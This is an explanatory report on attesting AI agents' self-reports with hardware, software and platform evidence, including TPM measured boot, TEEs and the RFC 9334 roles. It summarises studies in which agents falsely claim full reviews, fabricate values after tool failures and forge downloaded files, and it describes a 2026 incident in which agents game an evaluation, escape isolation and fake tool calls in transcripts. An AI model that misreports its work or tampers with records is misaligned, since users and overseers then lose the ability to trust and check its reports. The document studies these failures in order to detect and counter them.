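# Attestation of AI agents: using hardware, software and platform evidence to check what an agent says about itself

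## What attestation means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it plan, call tools and act in repeated steps. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or sending a message. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. As they work, agents report which model they run, which rules they follow and what they have done. The same model that does the work generates these self-reports as text, and nothing in that process ensures that they are accurate.

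*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an attestation as a verifiable claim "that a counterparty can use without trusting the issuer on its word". The report, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in August 2026, applies the term to claims about an agent, a tool or a piece of content. A claim about an agent might cover its model version, permissions or guardrails (programs that check or block the agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls). The counterparty still has to trust somebody, however, such as the maker of a chip or whoever keeps the list of approved software, and the value of the attestation depends largely on who that is.

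### One report, five claims

Take an invented example. A software company has a coding agent change its billing program. When the agent finishes, it reports that, running the approved model under the approved policy, it ran 200 tests and all passed. That one sentence makes four claims openly and a fifth by implication:

1. Which model and code ran: the approved model, inside the harness that the company approved with it.
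2. Which policy applied: the company's current rules on what the agent may touch.
3. Which actions the agent took: it ran 200 tests.
4. What the outcome was: every test passed.
5. Why the agent acted as it did: it ran the tests to find faults in its own change.

Any one of these claims can easily be false while the others are true. The hosting company might have substituted a cheaper model, and all 200 tests might still have passed. The right model might have run with last month's policy file. The agent might have run 140 tests, or none, and still written the sentence. Researchers have measured how often agents make false statements about their work. Or the agent might have run all 200 after deleting the checks that failed, in which case "200 tests, all passed" is true but misleads the user. Evidence that settles one claim may not settle the others. For instance, a fingerprint of the model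 file doesn't show how many tests the agent ran.

### Hashes, signatures and measured boot

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, changing one bit gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest as the first. So a model file of several hundred gigabytes has an identifier that fits on one line. A measurement is a hash of code, configuration or a model file, taken when the machine loads it.

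To make a digital signature, the holder of a private key uses it to compute a value from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the value matches the message. A valid signature shows that the message came from someone with the key and has not been altered since, but it does not show that the message is true. Suppose the company's harness signs the agent's report about the 200 tests. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) explains that this is not enough because every field in the signed record comes from the software whose integrity is in doubt, so "the witness is also the suspect". If someone swapped the model or switched off a safety filter, the altered system would still have the key and could produce valid signatures.

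What is needed is a description of the software from something that the software cannot rewrite. Measured boot is the established way to get one. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with its own keys and a small set of registers. Programs cannot write a value of their choosing into the registers that record the boot. They can only extend them:

new = H(old ∥ digest)

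The sign ∥ means that the two values are joined end to end before hashing. 3mdeb (2020), a firmware engineering company, published a script that predicts register values this way, by joining the old value to the new hash and hashing the result.

Two loading steps show why the rule is useful. The register starts at r₀, a row of zeros. The firmware, which runs first, hashes the bootloader (the small program that starts the operating system), obtains d₁, and extends the register before handing over control. The bootloader then hashes the operating system's kernel, obtains d₂, and does the same:

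r₁ = H(r₀ ∥ d₁)

r₂ = H(r₁ ∥ d₂) = H(H(r₀ ∥ d₁) ∥ d₂)

If an attacker replaces the bootloader, the firmware measures the false one and the register holds a different value, r₁′. The false bootloader then controls the machine and can extend the register with any value, but even the genuine kernel's digest d₂ gives H(r₁′ ∥ d₂), which differs from r₂. To reach r₂, the attacker would need to find an x for which H(r₁′ ∥ x) = r₂, which is infeasible with a good hash function. The attacker also cannot return the register to its starting value without restarting the machine, and then the firmware measures the false bootloader again. Loading the same two components in the reverse order also gives a different final value.

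Real boots involve many more steps. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* shows a log from an ordinary Ubuntu machine with 136 events that each extended a register. Not everything measured is a program. The boot software of systemd, a widely used set of Linux system components, also measures its own configuration file and, if the user has specified one, the kernel command line. Editing a single setting therefore changes the final value, and from the register alone a checker can learn only that something differs. In practice, the machine sends its event log along with the registers. The checker recomputes the extensions from the log, and if the result matches the register, the log contains the same digests that were used to extend it, in the same order.

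*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) explains that a TPM collects no measurements by itself and depends on another component to supply them. The document, also known as RFC 9334, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. In the layered boot it describes, the layer below a component normally measures that component before starting it, whereas an agent's self-report comes from the agent itself. The chain of measurements has to end somewhere, usually in code in read-only memory, and for that layer a verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's word.

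The chain must also extend beyond the kernel, or it leaves the agent out entirely. RFC 9334 allows the kernel to measure an application in turn, and an agent has several things to measure. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, which a hash of its weights can identify, from the configured agent, which a hash of its system prompt (its standing instructions) can help to identify. It also treats the running process separately, since one configuration may run as thousands of processes at once, as well as the authority that a person or company has delegated to the agent. Hashing the weights takes deliberate engineering, and Sokolov notes that not all deployments do it. If the server in the invented example never measured the weights file, even a flawless boot record does not support the claim about the approved model.

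### Quotes, nonces and trusted execution environments

Registers inside one machine are of little use to a checker elsewhere, so the TPM produces a quote, which is a statement of the current register values signed with a key the TPM holds. An attacker could record a quote while the machine was in order and replay it later. To prevent this, the checker first sends a nonce, an unpredictable value it has not used before, and the TPM signs it together with the register values. The checker can then reject a replayed quote because it contains the wrong nonce.

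The nonce shows when the quote was signed, but Birkholz and colleagues stress that the measured values may be much older. If the server booted on Monday and answers a challenge on Thursday, the quote is signed on Thursday but describes a record that began on Monday, and it omits any change that nobody measured in between. The state can also change just after the quote is sent. There are two other ways to establish freshness. One is a signed timestamp, which needs a clock that the checker can trust, and many protected environments have a clock only on the outside. The other is an identifier that a central distributor sends out at intervals and that all parties include in their messages until the next one arrives.

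A TPM also does little to stop a machine's owner from reading or altering a program once it is running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) addresses this by running code in a hardware-isolated area that the machine's operator cannot reach, and it can attest what it loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes how two current examples, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, work. The processor encrypts the protected area's memory so that neither the operating system nor the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several tenants) can read it. It also keeps a measurement of the code and configuration loaded at the start, and signs a report that binds this measurement to the checker's nonce. The checker then verifies that the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer, that the measurement matches a reference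 the checker accepts, and that the nonce is fresh.

If the company ran its coding agent this way, with the weights, harness and policy file all inside the measured area, three favourable answers would be good evidence for the first of the five claims. They would also show that the approved policy file was loaded. This holds only to the extent that the chip resists attack and its maker can be trusted. The report also covers only the launch, so it would be the same whether the agent then ran 200 tests or none.

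### Who produces the evidence and who judges it

RFC 9334 names the parties in any attestation exchange and the messages that pass between them, without specifying a protocol or a particular chip. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier evaluates it, and the relying party acts on the result. In the example, the attester is the machine on which the agent runs, the verifier is a separate checking service, and the relying party is the company's release system, which must decide whether to accept the new billing code.

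Attestation starts with evidence, a set of claims about the attester, such as a quote with its event log. Birkholz and colleagues set two conditions on how the attester gathers it. The part of the system being examined must be unable to give false information to the part that measures it. The evidence must also be tied to the system it describes, because otherwise a compromised machine could present a healthy machine's quote as its own.

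Evidence is a list of digests, which are meaningful only when compared with reference values. The hardware maker might supply these values for the firmware, the model's developer for the weights, and the company itself for the policy file. The verifier's rules may accept any value in a range or any member of a set, such as one of three model versions. In the agent's report, "the approved model" means a model whose digest is on someone's list, and whoever keeps that list decides what counts as approved.

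An endorsement is a secure statement, usually from the manufacturer, about what the attester can do. It is needed because anyone can generate a key on a laptop and sign invented register values with it. Typically, the endorsement is a certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the chip. It covers the device and its signing, but does not authorize the device to do anything. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an enterprise that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same maker.

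The verifier combines the three under its own policy and issues attestation results, which may be a plain pass or fail or a fuller set of claims. The verifier signs them, so the release system needs to trust only the verifier, which deals with the many chip makers and software publishers. The release system then applies its own policy and starts by assuming that the attester does not comply.

The RFC describes two ways for a relying party to get the verifier's results. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives the results, and presents them to any relying party. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the results. The passport model would be convenient for an agent that deals with many unfamiliar parties, but stored results may be out of date because they describe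 the machine as it was when the verifier checked it.

Two features of the scheme matter more for agents than for routers and laptops. An agent is often spread over several machines, with the model on one, the harness on another and the tests on a third. RFC 9334 treats such a system as a composite device, in which each part produces evidence and a lead attester collects it. A quote from the machine with the model is not evidence about the machine with the tests. The RFC also defines separate roles for judging evidence and acting on the judgement, whereas the same software does both when a self-report stands alone, as Sokolov observes. But the RFC lets one organisation hold several roles, so a company can run the agent, keep the reference values and operate the verifier. This gives the company a useful internal control, but its customers are still taking its word.

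*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), published by the IETF as RFC 9711, specifies a format that can carry both evidence and attestation results. A token is a protected list of named claims, written in JSON or a compact binary equivalent. The simplest example in the standard holds a nonce, a device serial number, a manufacturer number, and the name and version of the software. None of the claims that the standard defines is specific to a language model, a system prompt or an agent's policy, so someone attesting an agent would have to put digests of these into the general claim for software measurements or define new claims, which the standard permits. The standard also sets no minimum level of security for the thing described. Some implementations keep the signing key in a TPM and others rely on simple software defences, so two tokens that look alike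 can deserve very different amounts of trust.

### Hardware, software and platform attestation

Evidence about agents comes from hardware, software and platforms. Hardware attestation is a statement about a machine's state, signed with a key held in a chip. The TPM quote from the company's server is an example.

Software attestation is evidence about the agent's code, model, prompt and policy, or a signed record that its own runtime makes of its actions. Sokolov's "action evidence package" is of this kind. It is a signed, append-only record of what the agent did, who or what authorised it, and how it turned out. In the example, it would be the harness's signed log of 200 test commands and their results.

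Platform attestation is evidence about the environment the agent runs in (firmware, hypervisor, operating system, scheduler), or evidence about the agent that this environment supplies. For example, the company's job scheduler, which the agent cannot modify, might record that it started the test program at 14:02 and that the program ended eleven minutes later without an error. This record is evidence about the agent's actions from a source outside the agent.

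Hardware, software and platform evidence overlap, because "hardware" refers to where the signing key is kept, while "software" and "platform" refer mostly to what the evidence describes or where it arose. A TPM quote that covers firmware is hardware attestation because a key in the TPM signs it, and it is also platform attestation because it describes the firmware. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, sets out a workflow for this kind of evidence from network equipment.

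Sources also use the words in conflicting senses. The IETF's *Network Device Attestation Workflow* (2019), a draft, uses "Platform Attestation" to mean evidence of which software started on a device, delivered through TPM registers, quotes and logs. Sokolov's "platform" verdict is the result of checking a hardware quote, and it can include a measurement of the model file, which others would call software. "Software attestation" is more likely to mislead. Sokolov applies it to records that the agent's runtime signs about itself, but it could equally describe Bicakci's proposal, a processor-signed measurement of the model, scoring rubric and prompt template. An operator who controls the runtime can forge the runtime's records, whereas forging the processor's measurement would require defeating the chip or getting a false reference value accepted. When a vendor advertises either term, it helps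 to ask who held the signing key and what that party could observe.

Different kinds of evidence can be combined. For example, Sokolov proposes binding the record of an agent's actions to a hardware quote, which provides evidence about the machine that wrote the record.

### What a measurement says about behaviour

Attestation depends on measurement, which can identify an agent's model but cannot show how that model will behave, and better chips will not remove this limit. A matching digest establishes only that the file on the server is, bit for bit, the approved model.

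For ordinary software, the gap between attesting a program and attesting its behaviour is often small. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that where the code is fixed and its execution path is determined, attesting the program in effect attests what it does. The test program in the example comes close to this. If someone attests the test program, the 200 tests and the code under test, the number of passes more or less follows. The agent's decision whether to start the test program doesn't follow in the same way, because it emerges from a reasoning process that nobody can fully specify at the time of measurement. Kurtz and Krawiecka call this gap between substrate and behaviour a defining open problem of the field.

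They and Otsuka and colleagues both emphasize nondeterminism, meaning that the same weights can give different outputs for the same input. This is a real problem, but it seems to be the smaller part of the difficulty. Even a model that always answered identically would be opaque, because no one can tell from its weights what it will do with an input that no one has tried. An agent keeps receiving new inputs, and a web page or source file may contain instructions that divert it from its task (prompt injection) while the measured weights and stored prompt remain unchanged.

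The claim about policy has the same weakness. Kurtz and Krawiecka recount an evaluation by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other. In one run they agreed that only one of them would be checked, against their stated policy, apparently because the models treated the policy as negotiable. A digest of the policy text would have matched throughout. Measuring a rule in a prompt shows only that the model received it. A separate program that blocks forbidden actions is more informative to measure, because its behavior follows from its code.

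A digest doesn't show whether two models are similar, because one extra hour of training changes it as completely as replacing the model with an unrelated one. But if testers have published how often the model with this digest misreports its work, a matching quote makes their figures relevant to the copy on the company's server, provided that the prompt, the tools and the kind of task are close to those in the tests. The figures support only a statistical inference about whether this particular report about 200 tests is accurate.

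In Bicakci's design, a language model helps a public agency score grant applications. He says attestation can show that the declared model and rubric processed the unaltered application and that nobody changed the output afterwards, but not that the score was a good one. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be firm evidence about the model and the policy file, with records from the harness or the scheduler to support the count of tests and their results. This evidence would not establish why the agent acted as it did. If the model wrote out its reasoning before it acted, the harness can sign that text, but the signature shows only that the wording has not changed since, and the text is still the agent's own report of why it ran the tests.

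## How accurately agents report their own work

A signature on an agent's report is worth little if the report is often false. Several research groups have measured how often agents' reports are false, mostly by giving an agent a task, recording its tool calls, and comparing the record with what the agent told the user at the end. The rates they found are high but vary a great deal with the task. They are also easy to misquote, because some are shares of all runs and others are shares of runs that had already gone wrong.

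### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents accurately reported which files they had read. It defines an agent as overclaiming when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its context contradicts. The context is the text available to the model as it works, including the results of its tool calls. The definition does not consider the quality of the work or whether the agent meant to mislead.

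The OverclaimBench test suite has five tasks. The agent audits the security of a billing service (100 files), reviews a cloud infrastructure configuration (100 files), decides whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files), vets a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files), or turns a software team's backlog into a planning brief (519 documents). Nothing was broken or missing. The largest set of files filled 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, so each of those models could have held all the text for any one task at once. The prompt asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review and put no pressure on it to claim success.

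To detect overclaims, Smyth and colleagues first listed the lines in each file that occur in no other file. They counted a file as "touched" if at least one of these lines appeared in the output of a tool call. A program computes this from the transcript, without any judgement by a model. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of touched and untouched files. It sorted the incomplete runs by whether the agent admitted the gap, left it out, or explicitly claimed a full review. The researchers call the last two groups misleading.

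The study ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Eight were proprietary and ran in their makers' command-line products, such as Claude Code and Codex. The other four were open-weight and ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, so it had 40 runs, while every other model had 100. The last three columns below give percentages of the incomplete runs only.

| Model | Touched every file | Falsely claimed a full review | Left the gap out | Misleading in total |
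|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.0% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.0% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.0% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
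| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.0% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18.0% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41.0% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22.0% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |
| All models | 32.1% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 80.4% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs they gave the user a wrong impression of what they had read. That is 622 runs, or about 55% of the total. The ranking of models depends on whether silence about the gap is counted along with explicit false claims. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, by far the lowest rate, but didn't mention the gap in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or claimed a full review.

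Silence about unread documents is weaker evidence of misreporting than an explicit false claim, because an agent may sensibly search 519 documents for the relevant passages instead of reading them all, and some readers would not expect a one-page brief to list what it left out. But the prompt had asked about scope, and agents made explicit false claims in more than half of the incomplete runs.

The researchers also planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a backup job that reports success when it has failed. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times as many. This ratio pools tasks of unequal difficulty, so part of the difference may depend on which tasks agents made false claims about. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed the most defects, 76.8%, but their admission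 let users know to check again.

A log of file access would have exposed every one of these overclaims, but it would miss others. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof file with a defective step and asked for the usual sign-off. In runs where the model certified the proof, it restated the defective step in its correct form, as if the file had contained the correct version. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the defective step was the only one without any, and that it had checked the argument line by line. A log would not contradict the claim of a line-by-line check, because it would show that the model had opened the file and received the defective line.

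Splitting the work among subagents (further agents that the main one starts and directs) improved the reviews but made agents less likely to admit when a review was incomplete. In a second experiment with six models, requiring subagents raised the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6% and cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among the incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Users were still better off overall, because with fewer incomplete reviews the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183.

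These rates come from demanding reviews, which the researchers designed to make thoroughness difficult because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. During development, they tested the tasks mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The study also used only five tasks. It is good evidence that current agents often misreport long, tedious work that they could have done, but it does not give a general rate of false reports.

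### When a tool returns nothing usable

The tools in OverclaimBench worked. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model calls the right tool correctly but gets back nothing it can use. They wrote 1,024 queries for 16 invented company systems. Answering each query required an exact value that only the tool could supply, such as the balance of a particular account. The test harness forced the model to call the tool, and every call returned the same unusable reply.

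There were eight kinds of failure. In two of them, a server error and a timeout, the reply carried the status "error". In the other six the status was "ok", but the value was redacted, corrupted, out of date, cut off, empty or in the wrong structure. A judge model sorted each response into one of four classes:

- an honest report, which withholds the value and blames the failed tool;
- a fabrication, which presents a value without a warning;
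- an unfaithful refusal, which withholds the value but invents a reason, such as a lack of permission to see account balances;
- a hedged answer, which gives a value and warns that it may be wrong.

The dishonest rate is the share of fabrications and unfaithful refusals together:

DR = (N_F + N_U) / N

The main results cover the 688 queries where the requested value fell within the tool's declared purpose. For other queries, when a request was refused as out of scope, that reason might have been true.

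With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, the rate was 10.17% under a neutral prompt, 14.10% with an instruction to base the answer on the tool's value, and 24.67% under the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. The CrewAI figure is not strictly comparable with the others because it comes from a simplified single-turn replay. Sethi and colleagues also read the standard prompts of nine such frameworks and found no instructions in any of them for handling a tool failure.

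The kind of failure mattered far more than the prompt. Under the 14.10% prompt, the dishonest rate was 45.3% for redacted values, 23.3% for corrupted ones and 3.5% for replies that broke off before the value. The rate was zero for server errors and timeouts, and no more than 1.2% for either under any prompt in the breakdown. The model almost always reported the failure when the reply included an explicit error, but it often gave an answer anyway when it had to infer the failure.

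Some of these answers are less serious than the word "fabrication" suggests. Besides invented balances, the class includes responses that repeat the unusable content as if it were the answer ("The current balance is #Zx!!"), which a user would spot at once.

As a remedy, Sethi and colleagues tested an instruction to print a status line, either OK or FAILED, before the answer, with a list of the cases that count as failure. It cut the dishonest rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. Instructions to verify the tool's output, without a named failure status, lowered the rate only to 4.51% or 6.54%. They conclude that the model needs an approved alternative to answering. The status-line instruction reduced the rate proportionally less when added to three frameworks' own prompts, from 28.29% to 6.09% for CrewAI on a held-out set of systems, from 13.41% to 3.56% for LlamaIndex, and from 12.06% to 5.81% for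 smolagents.

The harness can also check the status line automatically. When the model printed FAILED, the answer below it was an honest report more than 99.6% of the time, but when the model left the line out, it fabricated an answer almost half the time. Every tool reply in the benchmark was unusable, so these figures do not show how often the instruction would make a model report failure when the tool had worked.

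Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents longer tasks and got a much worse result. They wrote 200 tasks that the agent could not complete as instructed. In some, they disabled the file-reading tool. In others, the file opened but contained nothing relevant, or the intended file was unreadable and there was a decoy with a similar name. The rest asked the agent to download a document when it had no download tool, and some of these documents did not exist.

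The study tested eleven models, none newer than 2025. With the file reader disabled, agents failed to report the problem in 62.5% of runs on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the download tool was missing, agents hid the failure in 72% of runs, and in 22% they wrote a file themselves and passed it off as the download. When the requested document did not exist, they forged a file in 45% of runs. The standard for honesty was lenient, since any hint in the response or the file that the content was synthetic was enough for the agent to count as honest. Forged files matter for attestation because they would pass a simple check of the outcome, such as whether a file with the requested name exists, but would fail a check against a record of where the file came from.

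In Guo and colleagues' tests, the disabled file readers returned error messages, but most models still hid the failure. The model in Sethi and colleagues' tests almost never hid a failure after receiving such a signal. The prompt alone does not explain the difference, because Guo and colleagues ran their agents in smolagents, and Sethi and colleagues found no dishonesty after signalled failures under the smolagents prompt.

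A likelier explanation is that Guo and colleagues' agents could substitute something for the missing information. An agent that cannot open a report can search the web, read a neighbouring file or pick an option from a multiple-choice list, but the balance of an invented account is not available elsewhere. Their follow-up tests with three models are consistent with this. When they dropped the required answer format, the share of runs that hid the failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for a DeepSeek model, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. The two studies used different models and judges, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, clear error messages seem to be enough to get agents to report a failure in a single lookup, but not in a task with several steps. They cannot help in a case like OverclaimBench, where no tool fails.

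### What users and developers report

All of these rates come from tasks that researchers designed. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead examined 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 software projects. They counted an episode of misalignment whenever a developer visibly pushed back against what the agent had done. According to Smyth and colleagues, who cite the study, inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of those episodes, not 22.58% of all sessions.

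Developers also push back only on false reports they notice. The data therefore miss any false report that everyone believed, which makes the count a poor guide to the total. During the study period, the overall rate of misalignment declined while the share of inaccurate self-reports grew. The pushback count alone can't show whether agents improved faster at other things than at reporting or developers became better at catching false reports.

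In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied user complaints. They collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of an agent departing from what its user expected. In 679 of these (10.3%), the agent had misrepresented its actions. One user found that an agent had reported updating 15 files when it had not updated one of them. Because the 10.3% is a share of complaints, and people post about what annoys them, it does not measure how often agents misreport their work either. It also is not comparable with Tang and colleagues' 22.58%, because the two groups used different lists of failures and counted different events.

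The same researchers then showed written scenarios of 23 kinds of failure to 73 experienced users. The failures that users rated as more severe tended to be ones they expected to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between severity and visibility was −0.61). Misrepresented actions were among the failures rated both severe and hard to notice. For failures of this type, users tended to check the work by hand. One participant, describing an agent that had exceeded its task, routinely reviewed the changes before accepting them instead of trusting the agent's summary.

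Model developers know of the problem and discuss it in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe its testing. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in the models' system cards, and acknowledges in the card for Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding traffic. These disclosures are useful, but each company chooses the tests and grades its own model, so a customer who uses the scores to decide how far to trust an agent's reports is also trusting the developer.

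### Error, missing information and deception

Suppose that the coding agent from the invented example ran 140 tests and reported 200. It may have miscounted the 140 results in its context, which would be an error. The test program's output may have been cut off, and the agent may have assumed that all of the 200 tests it expected had run, which would be an inference from missing information. Or the agent may have identified the correct number and still reported 200 so that the user would believe it, which would be deception. The user is equally misled in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Better bookkeeping helps against errors, explicit failure messages help against bad inferences, and only evidence that the agent cannot influence helps against deception.

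Sethi and colleagues designed their test so that the tool never supplied the value, which meant any value in the answer was a guess or a repetition of unusable content. Their main finding is also evidence against deception in that setting, because a model inclined to hide failures would be expected to hide a timeout as readily as a redacted field.

In OverclaimBench, the agent's context usually contained the list of files and the results of its own tool calls, so it could have checked whether it had reviewed everything. This largely rules out missing information as the cause of false claims of full review, but they could still be errors or deception. A model that loses track of which of 519 documents it has opened would produce the same transcript as one that knows it skipped some and conceals this. Reviews by subagents are an exception, because the main agent may have received only a subagent's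 statement that it had read everything, and repeating that statement is closer to misplaced trust than to lying.

Guo and colleagues use the word "deception", but their definition does not require intent. They score the final report R and the actual record τ (the sequence of actions and results) for whether each indicates success at the goal g, and they call it deception when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

An honest mistake about the outcome would also satisfy this inequality. Some of Guo and colleagues' logs contain more evidence than the definition requires. In one run, an agent searching for a drug dose recorded that it had found none, then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Neither lost information nor a miscount explains that answer, because the agent had already recorded that it had no dose. The log still does not establish a purpose, and Guo and colleagues suggest that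 training which rewards complete and helpful-looking answers could produce this behaviour without any aim to deceive.

Smyth and colleagues offer a similar explanation: if graders see only the final report during training, a convincing claim to have finished the task is rewarded as much as finishing it. They did not test this, but they note that when OpenAI's earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI attributed them to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

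The studies of users show only that someone objected to a report. A developer's complaint or a Reddit post doesn't show what was in the model's context when it wrote the false statement.

The clearest signs of deliberate concealment come from a security incident. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' transcripts. Smyth and colleagues report that agents that expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts tried out ways to tamper with them, and that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Tampering with a transcript because someone will check it is hard to describe as an error. It also undermines the method of most studies in this field, which check an agent's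 report against its transcript. That method works only if the agent cannot write to the transcript, which is one reason to keep records outside the agent's process.

### Can the model become a better witness?

If models could learn to report accurately, attestation of their actions would be less necessary. The simplest approach is to ask them to. When Guo and colleagues explicitly instructed three models not to guess and to report any anomaly, the share of runs that hid a failure fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. Together with the results for the status line for failed tools, this shows that prompts reduce misreporting a good deal but don't eliminate it, and how much remains depends on the task.

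Training has had mixed results. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. OpenAI also took measures against deception in GPT-5. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 never hid the fact that a requested document did not exist, but it hid the failure in 72.5% of runs when only the download tool was missing and in 62.5% when the file reader was broken. In OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody has published what these rates would have been without the training, so it may have helped, but it clearly did not carry over to every kind of task.

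OpenAI tried a different arrangement in late 2025. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 to answer first and then, on request, write a separate "confession" stating where the answer fell short of its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing admitted in it changed the reward for the answer. This was meant to remove the penalty for admitting a fault, since a model that gets one reward for the whole response loses reward by pointing out its own shortcut. They found that the model often confessed to faults that its answer had concealed, and that training made the confessions modestly more honest.

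The method depends on telling the truth being the easiest way for the model to earn the confession's reward. This is plausible where the grader can detect a false confession, and less plausible where it can't. A model also can't confess what it hasn't noticed, so the agents that silently corrected a defective proof and certified it might well report no problem. The confession is also a self-report, so a relying party has to check it or trust it, like any other.

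Another approach is to ignore what the model writes and read its internal state. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, did this for three small open models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers. Xu and colleagues recorded these numbers at the end of the input for each step the agent took. They then joined three parts: the numbers h₁ from the first step, which reflect the task as the user set it; a weighted average c of the two or three steps before the last, with more weight on later ones; and the numbers h_T from the last step, in which the agent writes its report. A simple classifier, called a probe, turns the combined list z into a probability p that the report will overstate what the agent achieved:

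z = [h₁ ; c ; h_T]

p = σ(w·z + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The same formula also works during the task if the current step replaces the last one, so the probe can give a warning before the agent finishes.

They collected 3,210 runs for training and testing, many of them on the impossible tasks that Guo and colleagues had devised. The probe reached an AUC between 0.91 and 0.93. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen false report scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing would give 0.5. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are correct with the share of false reports it detects, was between 0.79 and 0.80. If those two shares were equal, about one warning in five would be a false alarm, and the probe would miss about one false report in five.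 The best language-model judges, some of which read the agent's entire record, reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.84 and an F1 of 0.70 to 0.77.

The 3,210 runs consist of 940 false reports of success, 839 honest reports of failure and 1,431 real successes. On this mixture, a detector that could tell only whether the task had failed would score an AUC of about 0.82 and an F1 of about 0.69. The probe beats this baseline by a fair margin, so it picks up something about the coming report beyond whether the task failed. The judges beat the baseline by much less.

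Xu and colleagues also used the probe to intervene. When the estimated risk passed 0.5, the system instructed the agent to check its progress or its draft report against the evidence it had obtained. On their test tasks, this reduced false reports under a neutral prompt from 73.6% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 19.3% for Gemma3-12B. Adding a strict instruction to be honest lowered the rates further, to 9.8% and 14.0%. The average reduction of 40.6% in their abstract is in percentage points, from about 57% to about 16%, which is a relative reduction of roughly 70%.

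Even at best, about one report in ten on these tasks was false. The models are also far smaller than those companies use for serious work, and running such a probe requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model do not have. The hosting company could run the probe for them, but they would then need evidence that it had done so. The probe also does not reveal intent, so Xu and colleagues avoid the word "deception" and speak of a mismatch between the report and the record.

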